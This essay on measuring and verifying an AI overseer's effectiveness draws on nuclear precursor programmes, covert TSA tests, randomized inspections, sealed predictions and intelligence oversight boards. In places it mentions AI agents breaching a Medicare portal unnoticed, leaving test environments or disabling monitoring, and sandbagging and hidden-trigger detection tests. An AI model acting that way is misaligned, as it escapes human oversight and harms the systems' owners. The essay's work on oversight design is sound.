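The Federal Reserve published its own review in under seven weeks. The inspector general took until September, but that inquiry did not depend on anyone at the Federal Reserve agreeing that it was needed. In Australia, by contrast, the government chose to set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents. Services Australia is helping with the review, even though it failed to notice this incident.

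The threshold for an AI inquiry should depend on more than money. The Medicare breach may have caused little financial loss, but it showed that an agent could enter a government system unnoticed. It might be better to open an inquiry whenever an AI agent enters an outside organisation's systems without authorisation, with a fuller inquiry for serious cases. This would still miss the German wiki posts, which, as The Next Web points out, did not clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breach or serious harm.

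The third rule would make the overseer's file public after an incident, except for specific redactions approved by someone outside the overseer. The file would show when the overseer examined the model, what it found, what it told the developer and what happened next. Instructions for exploiting a weakness could stay secret. Legislators would have to make the rule binding before any incident, because an overseer whose file looks bad will have the strongest reasons to withhold it. A government that will not publish even the framework for its reviews, such as the US government, is unlikely to release such a file voluntarily.

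Releasing files only after failures would still give an unfair picture. Suppose an overseer finds serious dangers in 20 models, persuades developers to fix 19 and acts too slowly on the last, which then causes harm. The public would see only the last file. Regular reports on less serious incidents and their repair would help correct this, as would releasing a random sample of old files in which nothing went wrong.

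### Whether such rules would make people less candid

Developers may tell an overseer less if they expect the public to read what they said after an accident. Examiners may also write more cautiously, or record every minor concern to protect themselves later. Recording more concerns may not lead to decisive action, as SVB's 31 open findings did not.

The rules can reduce these effects. The released file could cover the overseer's own findings and decisions while leaving out most of what the developer submitted in confidence. It could also show which concerns the overseer thought most urgent and what deadlines it set, so that listing many concerns would be a weak defence. A developer that had disclosed a danger early would benefit from a file that proved it.

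Voluntary disclosure has also been unreliable, so a mandatory rule would put less at risk than the objection suggests. OpenAI voluntarily told Services Australia about the breach, but only four weeks after recording it. The company told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A common rule would also spare honest developers the disadvantage of publishing incidents that their competitors hide.

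The objection is harder to answer when it concerns searching for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer a reason not to search. Treating prompt notice leniently and penalizing concealment heavily would help, but only if developers who conceal incidents run a real risk of being caught. Developers would therefore also have to be required to keep records of what their agents do and to let outside investigators search those records.

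## What can be measured and published in place of the missing catastrophe?

Even in a year when nothing goes badly wrong, an overseer could use records of what AI agents do to count precursors, which are events that did little or no harm but were a step toward a catastrophe. Catastrophes are so rare that people learn little from their absence, whereas precursors may happen every month. Regulators in other fields count precursors, and some also stage mock attacks, compare inspected sites with uninspected ones, or publish figures on the faults they find. An AI overseer could use all of these methods without publishing anything that helps an attacker, though each gives someone a chance to make the figures look better than they should.

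### How the nuclear regulator counts near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme mainly aims to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants rather than the risk from each one. A combined estimate is useful to a public trying to judge the regulator, which is responsible for all the plants.

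Analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. If a plant loses its outside power supply, for example, its emergency diesel generators should start and keep the cooling system running. The analysts take the loss of power as given and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment would also fail for the core to be damaged. If a generator turns out to have been broken for 96 days, they calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage over those days.

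The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) defines a fault of this second sort as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. For a sudden event such as a power loss, the threshold is one in a million or the plant's own figure for a specified serious loss of cooling, whichever is higher. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth after an inspection finding about a failed generator at the Waterford plant, for which the operator had filed no report.

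The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began. Anyone can look up which pump or generator failed, and when. These details are fairly safe to publish because the operator has usually repaired the equipment by then.

### What a precursor count can show

Suppose that AI systems cause an average of 20 precursors a year with an effective overseer and 40 with an idle one. If the precursors are independent of one another, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k events when the average is m is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The public sees 20 in one year. The likelihood ratio in favour of the effective overseer is then

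(e^(−20) × 20^20) / (e^(−40) × 40^20) = e^20 / 2^20 ≈ 460

Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the overseer was effective should now be 99.8 per cent confident that it is. With the yearly catastrophe risks used earlier, 1 per cent and 2 per cent, the same confidence would require about 600 years without a catastrophe.

This result depends on people finding the same share of precursors under either overseer, which is unlikely. Suppose that 80 precursors happen each year with an idle overseer and 40 with an effective one. The idle overseer learns of a quarter of them and publishes a count of 20, while the effective one learns of them all and publishes 40. A published count of 20 would then be 460 times as probable with the idle overseer, but anyone who used the first calculation would conclude the opposite.

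The number of findings can also fall because inspectors check less. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* shows that security findings at nuclear sites fell by 48 per cent in 2025, although inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to its shift towards inspecting the greatest risks. In June 2025 it also told inspectors to make only the minimum number of checks unless a plant performed badly. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall, if any, came from better security and how much came from fewer checks.

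Developers may also hide precursors. If the averages are again 20 and 40, and there is a 10 per cent chance that developers under an idle overseer conceal half of their precursors, the likelihood ratio for a count of 20 drops from about 460 to just under 10. Even a 1 per cent chance would cut it to about 82. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how sure people are that the reports are complete.

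Late reports cause a milder version of this problem. In a separate list of serious events involving nuclear materials, the NRC had to include one from fiscal year 2024 that nobody had identified as a candidate until January 2026. An overseer should therefore revise old totals openly when it learns of more events.

Precursors also come in groups. Two of the ten in 2024 came from the same generator fault at neighbouring reactors at the Susquehanna plant. If AI precursors came in batches of five, each batch from a single cause, a count of 20 would represent only four independent events, compared with an average of eight under an idle overseer. The likelihood ratio would be e^4 / 2^4, or about 3.4.

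### Precursors that matter more than others

Hunter counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total estimated risk, so on average each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A regulator that prevented 37 of the minor ones would halve the count but reduce the total risk by only about 18 per cent. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up the estimated risk from all precursors.

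The choice of threshold also affects the count. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor, and analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million. They did not count the fire, because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A power loss at the South Texas plant in July did count, at four in a million. The NRC has technical reasons for adjusting thresholds to each plant, but a regulator could also raise them to improve its record.

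The 74 precursors were the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. An earlier NRC report had counted 149 in a decade. Hunter infers from the lack of a rising trend that the NRC's oversight remains effective. The trend is not enough to show this, because careful operators could produce it under a weak regulator, and it could also occur if the regulator had been equally weak for all ten years. With so few events, a worsening problem can also be hard to detect. Precursors from failed emergency generators reached 16 in the last three years, equal to the most on record, but their ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

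An AI overseer could start counting precursors to a catastrophe now, such as an agent leaving its test environment, entering an outside organisation's systems without permission or disabling the software that monitors it. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would have counted as one. The overseer could not yet calculate how close each event came to a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts have a detailed model of the equipment that would have to fail before a core melted, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's break-in might lead to mass deaths.

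The overseer should also publish how thoroughly developers searched their records, since a developer that searched none would have nothing to report. A rate, such as precursors per million runs searched, would be fairer than a total and would account for the growing use of agents. Developers could still lower the rate by searching mostly harmless runs, so someone else would have to choose the sample. If the overseer changed its definition of a precursor, it could publish the rate under both definitions for a few years.

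### Testing the overseer without warning

Supervisors can test how well an overseer detects danger by staging threats. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sent undercover auditors through airport checkpoints run or overseen by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The inspector general's official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), is one page long and omits the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. Congressional committees received the full report.

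The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress a little more in public. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling". His auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results at all of them. Officials who had seen the results had already given journalists a figure. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests.

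People can learn much more from a few tests than from a few years without a catastrophe. Suppose an effective AI overseer finds 80 per cent of the dangers that testers hide in the models it reviews, and a poor one finds 40 per cent. Finding eight out of ten is then about 28 times as likely for an effective overseer as for a poor one. At the yearly risks given earlier, it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to provide equally strong evidence.

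The public also needs to know how difficult the tests were. In 2013 the TSA's administrator, John Pistole, called the agency's own undercover testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners would do. On that view, failing a test is weak evidence of how screeners would handle an ordinary attacker. Roth's auditors had no special knowledge or training, which made the 2015 failures harder to excuse. An overseer can publish how skilled the testers were and how much they knew in advance without revealing where they hid anything.

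Repeated tests can also show whether an agency has improved. Roth reported that screening of checked baggage was no better in 2014 than in 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it in those years. An agency has to know why it failed in order to improve, and in 2008 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the TSA record the causes of failed tests. But publishing recommendations is a poor substitute for publishing results. After a later round of tests, International Airport Review reported that the TSA would carry out eight recommendations, but what lawmakers had heard about the failures stayed classified, so readers could not tell whether the agency had done better than in 2015.

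### How people get warning of a test

Covert tests are hard to keep secret. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) describes an email about an earlier series of tests at 14 airports in 2006. Airline security staff had written a warning that described one of the testers and mentioned boarding passes with altered dates, and the TSA's communications centre emailed it to about 388 employees. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it, including four at airports that the auditors had yet to visit.

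TSA officials did not tell the auditors about the email, although the auditors still had 11 airports to test and could have changed their methods. The TSA denied that anyone had meant to tip off staff and said the officer who sent the email thought the testers might be impostors. The inspector general found this hard to believe, because nobody had alerted the police or the TSA's intelligence section. Whatever the motive, a high score at those 11 airports would have been difficult to interpret.

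The NRC runs mock attacks on nuclear plants, which members of the military's special operations forces help plan. These test the plants rather than the regulator, much as an AI overseer tests developers. The NRC publishes totals and keeps the details secret. In 2025 it ran 33 exercises and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Each plant's operator knows that an exercise is happening, because it fields a second guard force while the normal guards protect the site. The exercises therefore show how well guards respond when they expect an attack.

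The published totals depend heavily on the NRC's judgement. From 2018 to 2025, zero to two exercises a year were ineffective, and the NRC classed every one of those failures as having very low security significance. After 2028, it plans to stop conducting the exercises and instead observe one that each plant runs. Plant managers would then have more influence over how hard their own test is, so an unchanged pass rate would be weaker evidence of security than it is today.

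An AI overseer's supervisors could ask a developer to submit a model with a hidden flaw, such as a willingness to help with a cyberattack when a request contains a particular phrase, and see whether the overseer finds it. AISI came close to this when it tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team builds models with hidden behaviour and another tries to detect it. That test measured how well the methods work when everyone knows there is a game. A surprise test would also show whether reviewers use the methods properly in their routine work.

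Few developers submit frontier models, so reviewers might recognise a doctored one. Testers could instead hide smaller problems in ordinary material, for example by removing a worrying result from a developer's safety report to see whether the reviewers ask for it. The testers would have to tell the overseer what they had changed before it made a real decision about the model.

The same method can correct a precursor count. Suppose testers secretly stage 20 harmless break-ins by AI agents and developers report 10 of them. If developers also report 20 real precursors, and these are about as easy to notice as the staged ones, there were probably about 40 real precursors.

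### Comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces

A test can show that an overseer detects dangers, but not that its work makes anyone safer. To find out whether it does, researchers need similar cases that the overseer left alone. Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can mislead, because inspectors tend to visit the places they worry about, so good inspectors might appear to cause accidents. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that adjust for such differences can be highly inaccurate.

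California's workplace safety agency offered a way round this by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent) and their cost fell by 26 per cent (about 8 to 51 per cent). Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

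The study is not quite a randomised experiment. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the evidence, rates it "moderate". Levine and colleagues did not have the list the agency had randomly chosen from, so they had to find matching firms in the same industry and region. Some of those firms might have been on the inspection list but not visited, since inspectors had some discretion. Before the inspections, though, the two groups had similar injury records and trends.

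The researchers counted injuries using compensation claims, which employers might also have discouraged workers from filing. But minor injuries are probably the easiest to hide, and hiding them would reduce the number of claims by a larger percentage than their total cost. The estimated cost fell by a larger percentage than the number, though both estimates are too imprecise to settle whether employers discouraged claims.

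### Why strict supervision can look like failure

Bank supervision provides another natural comparison. Some American banks alternate between state examiners and stricter federal ones. When the financial crisis began in 2007 and 2008, the rota determined which examiner a bank was due to get next. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used this timing to estimate the effects of strict supervision. At the end of 2007, banks due a federal examiner looked much the same as those due a state one.

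Strict supervision made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average probability in the sample was 3.4 per cent. Among the 116 banks that failed, strict supervision brought the failure forward by about 432 days. It also seems to have saved the deposit insurance fund about 9 cents for every dollar of the failed bank's assets, against an average loss of 22 cents, although this estimate is less certain. Supervisors had forced banks to admit their losses and closed them before the losses grew. Part of the saving may also have come from closing banks in better shape than those lenient examiners closed.

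Anyone who judged these supervisors by the number of failed banks would have preferred the lenient ones. An AI overseer could face the same problem if people judged it by how many models developers withdrew or how many dangers became public, because a strict overseer might increase both numbers while reducing harm.

The strictness also slowed lending, which grew by 5.8 percentage points less at strictly supervised banks between 2008 and 2013. Correia and colleagues do not claim to know whether the public was better off overall. The effect on lending may depend on the circumstances. *The death of a regulator* studies banks that came under stricter supervision after the government abolished their old supervisor, and finds that they increased lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent. An evaluation of an AI overseer should measure delays and lost benefits as well as safety.

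Too few frontier models exist for a study like the Californian one, which covered 818 workplaces. An overseer that reviewed 20 models a year would need about 41 years to reach that number, and few people would accept leaving half of the models unreviewed for an experiment. But thousands of companies run AI agents built on those models. An overseer with too few staff to inspect every company could choose some at random and later compare how often agents at the inspected and uninspected companies gained unauthorised access.

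A developer may respond to an inspection by repairing the agent for all its customers. The uninspected companies would then become safer too, and the inspections would seem to have had no effect. The overseer could also test many outcomes and publish only the flattering one, unless it announced beforehand which outcome it would measure and how.

An overseer could assign review teams to frontier models by rota, as the bank examiners did, and record which team reviewed which model. This would cost almost nothing. After some years, researchers could check whether models reviewed by the stricter teams had fewer incidents.

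### Counting the flaws that developers fixed

The most direct evidence that an overseer did some good is a danger that it found and the developer removed. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) defines effective bank supervision similarly, as promptly assessing risks, identifying material shortcomings and making sure banks fix them in time. By this definition, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors fell short at the last step.

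Government testing institutes can cite some repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American centre, then called CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI chose to publish these accounts and had its own reputation to consider. They are still more informative than a year without a catastrophe, because they describe something the institutes did.

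An overseer could regularly publish how many flaws it found, how serious they were, how many the developer fixed before release and how long the fixes took. It could also report whether it repeated the attack after the fix, since that is much stronger evidence than the developer's assurance that the flaw is gone. The overseer could keep the technique behind an attack secret for longer, because it might still work on other models.

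The number of flaws found does not reveal how many the overseer missed. If two teams search the same model separately, they can make an estimate by the method that ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to the lake, and sees how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For flaws in a model, the formula is

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B / flaws found by both

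Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three flaws appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 100, and about 68 remain. Each team's own count is the same in both cases, so publishing only those counts would not show the difference.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same methods, they will find the same easy flaws and underestimate the total. The British and American institutes have tested the same models, so they have the staff for such an exercise, but they would have to avoid sharing findings until both had finished.

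Counts of repairs are also easy to inflate. An overseer could report one weakness as five, or concentrate on trivial flaws. A developer could leave some easy flaws for the overseer to find and repair, so that both look good. Someone outside the overseer should therefore set the severity scale. Before the review begins, the developer could also record every flaw it already knows about, and the overseer could take credit only for the others.

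A published repair is good evidence that an overseer can find dangers and get them removed. As with the self-driving car's monitor, however, it does not show how much harm this prevented.

### Publishing totals and publishing later

Where individual cases are sensitive, an overseer can publish totals. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics does this for offshore oil and gas. Its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* page lists yearly reports on failures of the equipment that prevents blowouts, among other things. The bureau does not regulate oil companies, so its reputation does not depend on whether the numbers fall. An AI overseer could similarly let a statistical office publish its figures.

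An overseer can also rate individual companies without explaining the ratings. The NRC announces when a plant has a security finding above the lowest level, but does not describe the weakness. In banking, supervisors go further and publish how named banks performed in stress tests, which estimate the banks' losses in an imagined recession. Badev and colleagues report that this disclosure can make markets more careful and the financial system more stable, and that stress tests helped rebuild trust in supervisors during a crisis. The earlier worries about bank runs and attackers still apply.

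A fixed delay deals with some of those worries. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026, less than six months after the end of the year it covers. A year's delay would probably be enough for many AI findings, because developers replace models quickly. It would not always be enough, because newer models may inherit the same weakness and people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it indefinitely.

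The date of publication should be automatic. If officials decide case by case when a finding is safe to release, they can release the successes early and keep giving reasons to hold back the failures. An overseer could set a default delay of one year, have an outsider approve extensions, and publish the number of findings still on hold. If that number kept growing, people would at least know that the published findings were an incomplete sample.

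The drawback is that the public judges the overseer a year late. A minister deciding its budget this year would know how it performed with models that may no longer be in use.

### Predictions in a sealed envelope

An overseer that publishes its findings late might pretend that it had understood a danger all along. It can rule this out with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

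1. The overseer writes its predictions about a model in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It publishes the hash of the file and the date on which it will release the file itself.
3. On that date it releases the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

Without the random string, someone could guess the prediction by hashing a few likely ones, such as "this model is dangerous", and seeing which hash matched.

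A useful prediction gives a probability for something that outsiders will be able to check. For example, the overseer might give a 70 per cent chance that researchers will publish a way round a model's cyber safeguards within 90 days. Suppose it makes 20 predictions at 70 per cent and 14 come true. That result is about 5.2 times as likely if the true chance of each event was 70 per cent as it is if the chance was 50 per cent. At the earlier yearly risks, it would take about 162 years without a catastrophe to give the same ratio. Unlike those years, though, the predictions are evidence that the overseer understands the models rather than that it prevents catastrophes.

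The overseer should also do better than a simpler alternative. Correia and colleagues tested how well confidential ratings by bank supervisors, who have access to secret files, predicted bank failures. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, the ratings ranked the failing bank as riskier about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a formula based on the banks' accounts. For failures four to five years ahead, the formula did better, at 72 per cent compared with 66 for the ratings. An AI overseer could compare its predictions with those of forecasters who had seen only public information.

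An overseer could cheat here too, by sealing one prediction that a model is safe and another that it is dangerous, then opening only the one that proved correct. To prevent this, it would have to number its files, publish one for each model and open them all on time, with any unopened file counting as a failure. It could also make only easy predictions, but the comparison with public forecasters would reveal that.

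A good overseer might make its own predictions false. If it predicts that attackers will exploit a flaw and then persuades the developer to fix it, the attack will not happen. It should therefore predict things that its own work will not change, such as what a second team will find in the same version of the model.

### What an overseer could start now

None of these measures requires a catastrophe, but some need more cases than exist, or a better understanding of how AI might cause one.

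| Measure | What an AI overseer could publish now | What it could not yet establish |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors | Counts by type, with the number of agent runs searched | How close each event came to a catastrophe |
| Unannounced tests | The share of hidden dangers found, and the testers' skill | Reliable detection rates for each kind of danger |
| Comparison groups | A plan for random inspections of companies that use AI agents | The effect of reviewing frontier models |
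| Repairs | Number, severity and speed, with estimates from two separate teams | How much harm the repairs prevented |
| Sealed predictions | A hash for every model and a date for opening the file | A reliable score for any one developer |

The public would still need some assurance that the secret figures behind these publications were true. Sealed predictions would be the easiest to introduce, because a published 64-character hash reveals nothing about a model. Even the American review, which will not disclose how many models it has examined, could publish a fixed number of hashes each month, using hashes of random text to make up the number. It would have to publish each prediction's hash before anyone knew the outcome, because a later hash can't show that the prediction came first.

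## Who can check a claim of success that the public may not see?

A delegated reviewer is a person or body given access to secret material to judge an overseer on the public's behalf. By publishing a conclusion, the reviewer can help people learn from evidence they may not see. Even an overseer that publishes repairs, test scores and precursor counts needs such a reviewer to check that the figures are true. The reviewer's conclusion is informative only if the reviewer could have reached and published the opposite one.

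### Why an overseer's own word counts for little

Suppose the director of the testing institute tells parliament that its staff prevented five catastrophes last year, but that the details are secret. An effective institute might well make this claim, but so might an ineffective one whose staff wanted to protect its budget or sincerely overestimated their own work. If 95 per cent of effective overseers and 90 per cent of ineffective ones would make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The claim should then raise a 50 per cent belief that the institute is effective to about 51.4 per cent, roughly the same increase that five years without a catastrophe would justify at the yearly risks used earlier.

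A detailed claim of success is stronger evidence than a vague one, because outsiders can check names and dates against court records and other people's memories. An ineffective overseer that invented such details would risk being caught. American intelligence officials made a vaguer claim in 2013, and a reviewer with access to the files later tested it.

### The claim that surveillance had stopped 54 plots

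On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, to reveal that the agency was collecting records of nearly every call handled by certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers and the length of each call, but not the conversation. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act as its legal authority. Other leaked documents concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA collects the emails and calls of particular foreigners abroad with help from American companies.

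Two weeks later President Barack Obama said in Berlin that this information had averted at least 50 threats. ProPublica's *Claim on attacks thwarted by NSA spreads despite lack of evidence* (2013) traces what happened to the number. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee on 18 June that the programmes had helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events", and a week later he gave the number as 54. He usually chose his words carefully. In a July speech he divided the 54 into 42 plots and 12 cases of material support for terrorism, but one of his slides read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

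Politicians repeated the claim without its qualifications. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programmes had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. Another congressman, answering a voter's question about phone records, said the programme had interrupted 54 plots inside the United States. Several politicians who repeated the claim sat on the committee to which the NSA had sent its information, so access to the evidence did not stop them from overstating it.

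The full list was classified, and officials had publicly identified only four cases. Journalists found weaknesses in all four. One man had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group but had not plotted an attack. In another case, a tip from British intelligence had led the authorities to the suspect. Nobody had been charged over a supposed plot against the New York Stock Exchange, and the fourth investigation might have succeeded under older surveillance powers.

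Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the whole list, questioned Alexander in October. Alexander agreed that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. According to The Washington Times (2013), he also admitted that the phone database had foiled only one plot, or perhaps two.

### What the Board found in the classified files

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent agency that reviews whether American counterterrorism programmes adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. After the leaks, 13 senators asked it to investigate and write a public report. Its chairman described the investigation to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Members received classified briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the phone programme, and read inspector general reports and secret court opinions. Medine said the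 intelligence agencies had cooperated fully.

Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone programme. For each, the Board asked what the phone records had contributed and whether investigators could have learned the same thing less intrusively. It found that the records mostly duplicated what the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had discovered on its own. In four urgent investigations the NSA passed on phone numbers quickly, but this did not help to disrupt an attack. In one case the records arguably identified an unknown suspect. He had sent money abroad but was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

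The Board reported in January 2014 that it had not found a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it.

In July, PCLOB reached a very different conclusion about Section 702. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, Section 702 surveillance first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. By a rough count, these cases led to well over 100 arrests. About 40 of the cases concerned only foreign countries. Most of the details stayed classified, so the public had to trust the Board's totals.

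One investigation, which officials had cited as a success for both programmes, let the Board compare them directly. In September 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to watch the email account of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted messages from someone in the United States who urgently wanted to know how to mix explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. The Board credited Section 702, concluding that without this first tip the plot might have succeeded. The phone programme's only concrete contribution was a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

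The Board's judgement of what would have happened in 2009 without Section 702 is open to challenge, because the Board had no way to test it. The Board conceded that the government could sometimes have watched the same foreigners under the older law, which requires a court order for each target. But an order could take weeks, and the work of getting one limited how many people the government could watch.

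Congress replaced the bulk phone programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which the Board also reviewed. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) notes that the Board found the new programme led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that used the call records, only two gave the FBI information it did not already have.

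### What a favourable verdict is worth

Suppose a reviewer endorses 80 per cent of the effective programmes it examines and 20 per cent of the ineffective ones. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises confidence that a programme is effective from 50 to 80 per cent. An endorsement from a reviewer that endorses everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves that confidence at 50 per cent.

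The public often doesn't know which kind of reviewer it has. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the reviewer endorses everything, and it otherwise behaves as above, it will endorse an effective programme 86 per cent of the time and an ineffective one 44 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to just under 2, and an endorsement raises the belief from 50 to only about 66 per cent. A rejection is as informative as before, because a reviewer that endorses everything would never issue one, and it still lowers the belief from 50 to 20 per cent.

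The Board's rejection of the phone programme made its later approval of Section 702 more credible, since people knew that it did not approve everything. A reviewer could exploit this by rejecting one programme to gain a reputation for independence and then approving the next regardless of its merits. The Board's reasons for judging the two programmes differently make it less likely that it did this. The phone programme collected nearly everyone's records, whereas Section 702 targeted particular people the government already had some reason to watch, and the Board thought it unsurprising that the targeted programme produced more useful intelligence.

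The verdict on the phone programme is stronger than the one on Section 702, because the intelligence agencies compiled the list of successes themselves. If even their favourite examples did not show that the phone programme mattered, a random sample probably would not have either. Most of the cases the Board counted for Section 702 came from the same list, which cannot show how often the surveillance wasted effort or missed a plot. An AI overseer's reviewer should therefore choose its own sample of files, as well as reading the ones the overseer presents as successes.

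### MI5's counts and the committee that can check them

MI5, the British domestic security service, regularly publishes the number of terrorist plots it has disrupted. In October 2024 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that MI5 and the police had together disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots since March 2017. A year later he put the number at 19 since the start of 2020. Because the starting date had changed, nobody could subtract one total from the other to find how many plots MI5 and the police had disrupted in between.

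Counts of disrupted late-stage plots are more useful than a general assurance that MI5 is doing well. "Late-stage" excludes people who only talked about violence, and successful attacks are public, so readers can compare the number of plots disrupted with the number of attacks that succeeded. Some disrupted plots also lead to trials, where defence lawyers can challenge the evidence. But MI5 and the police decide which plots were late-stage, and they do not publish a list that would let readers check the total.

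Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see more. The prime minister consults the leader of the opposition and nominates its nine members from both Houses, and Parliament then appoints them. Like the American Board, it has reached both favourable and unfavourable verdicts. In 2015 it concluded that bulk interception by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was valuable and should continue. In 2018 it criticised MI5's handling of Salman Abedi, including its failure to monitor his travel. Abedi had killed 22 people at Manchester Arena the year before.

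The committee is also less independent than this record suggests. The prime minister can keep sensitive material out of its reports, and ministers can withhold some information from it. Its experience, together with the Board's, suggests four conditions that a delegated reviewer should meet:

1. The overseer and its political superiors cannot control the reviewer's appointment, removal or funding.
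2. The reviewer can see everything relevant, including material the overseer would prefer to leave out.
3. It has the expertise and staff to understand what it sees.
4. It can publish its verdict, and members who disagree can publish theirs.

### Appointment, removal and money

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official asked members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that the administration fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten when they did not comply. A third Democrat lost her seat at the same time but did not join their lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Board no longer had a quorum. Trump had nominated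 both plaintiffs in his first term, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

In May 2025 federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were illegal. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reports that LeBlanc welcomed the return of a quorum.

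A D.C. Circuit (2025) opinion took the opposite view that July. It argued that courts harm the public when they wrongly protect executive officials from the president, because this cuts a link between the people and the president they elected. It did not treat the loss of a quorum as an obstacle, because the Supreme Court had paused orders reinstating members of two labour boards despite similar arguments.

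The argument from elections is weaker for a body that reviews secrets, because voters can hold a president responsible for a secret programme only if they know how it performed. In 2014 they learned that from the Board. LeBlanc said in an interview transcript on Just Security that Europeans' assurance that the United States protected their personal data had also depended substantially on the Board's independent reporting.

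In 2014 the Board criticised a programme that the administration defended, even though presidents had appointed its members then too, so the power to remove members may matter more than the power to choose them. Congress could protect a reviewer of AI overseers by placing it outside the executive branch, as it did with the GAO, the federal auditing agency, whose head serves a 15-year term and answers to Congress.

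Officials can also weaken a reviewer by leaving its seats empty. Congress made the Board independent in 2007, but the Senate did not confirm its first members until August 2012, and Medine took office five days before the first leaks appeared. The phone programme ran for most of those years without any review by the Board. The British committee did not meet for more than seven months after the December 2019 general election because the government was slow to nominate members. When it did meet, its members rejected the candidate the government was understood to favour as chairman and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis. The party promptly expelled him from its parliamentary group.

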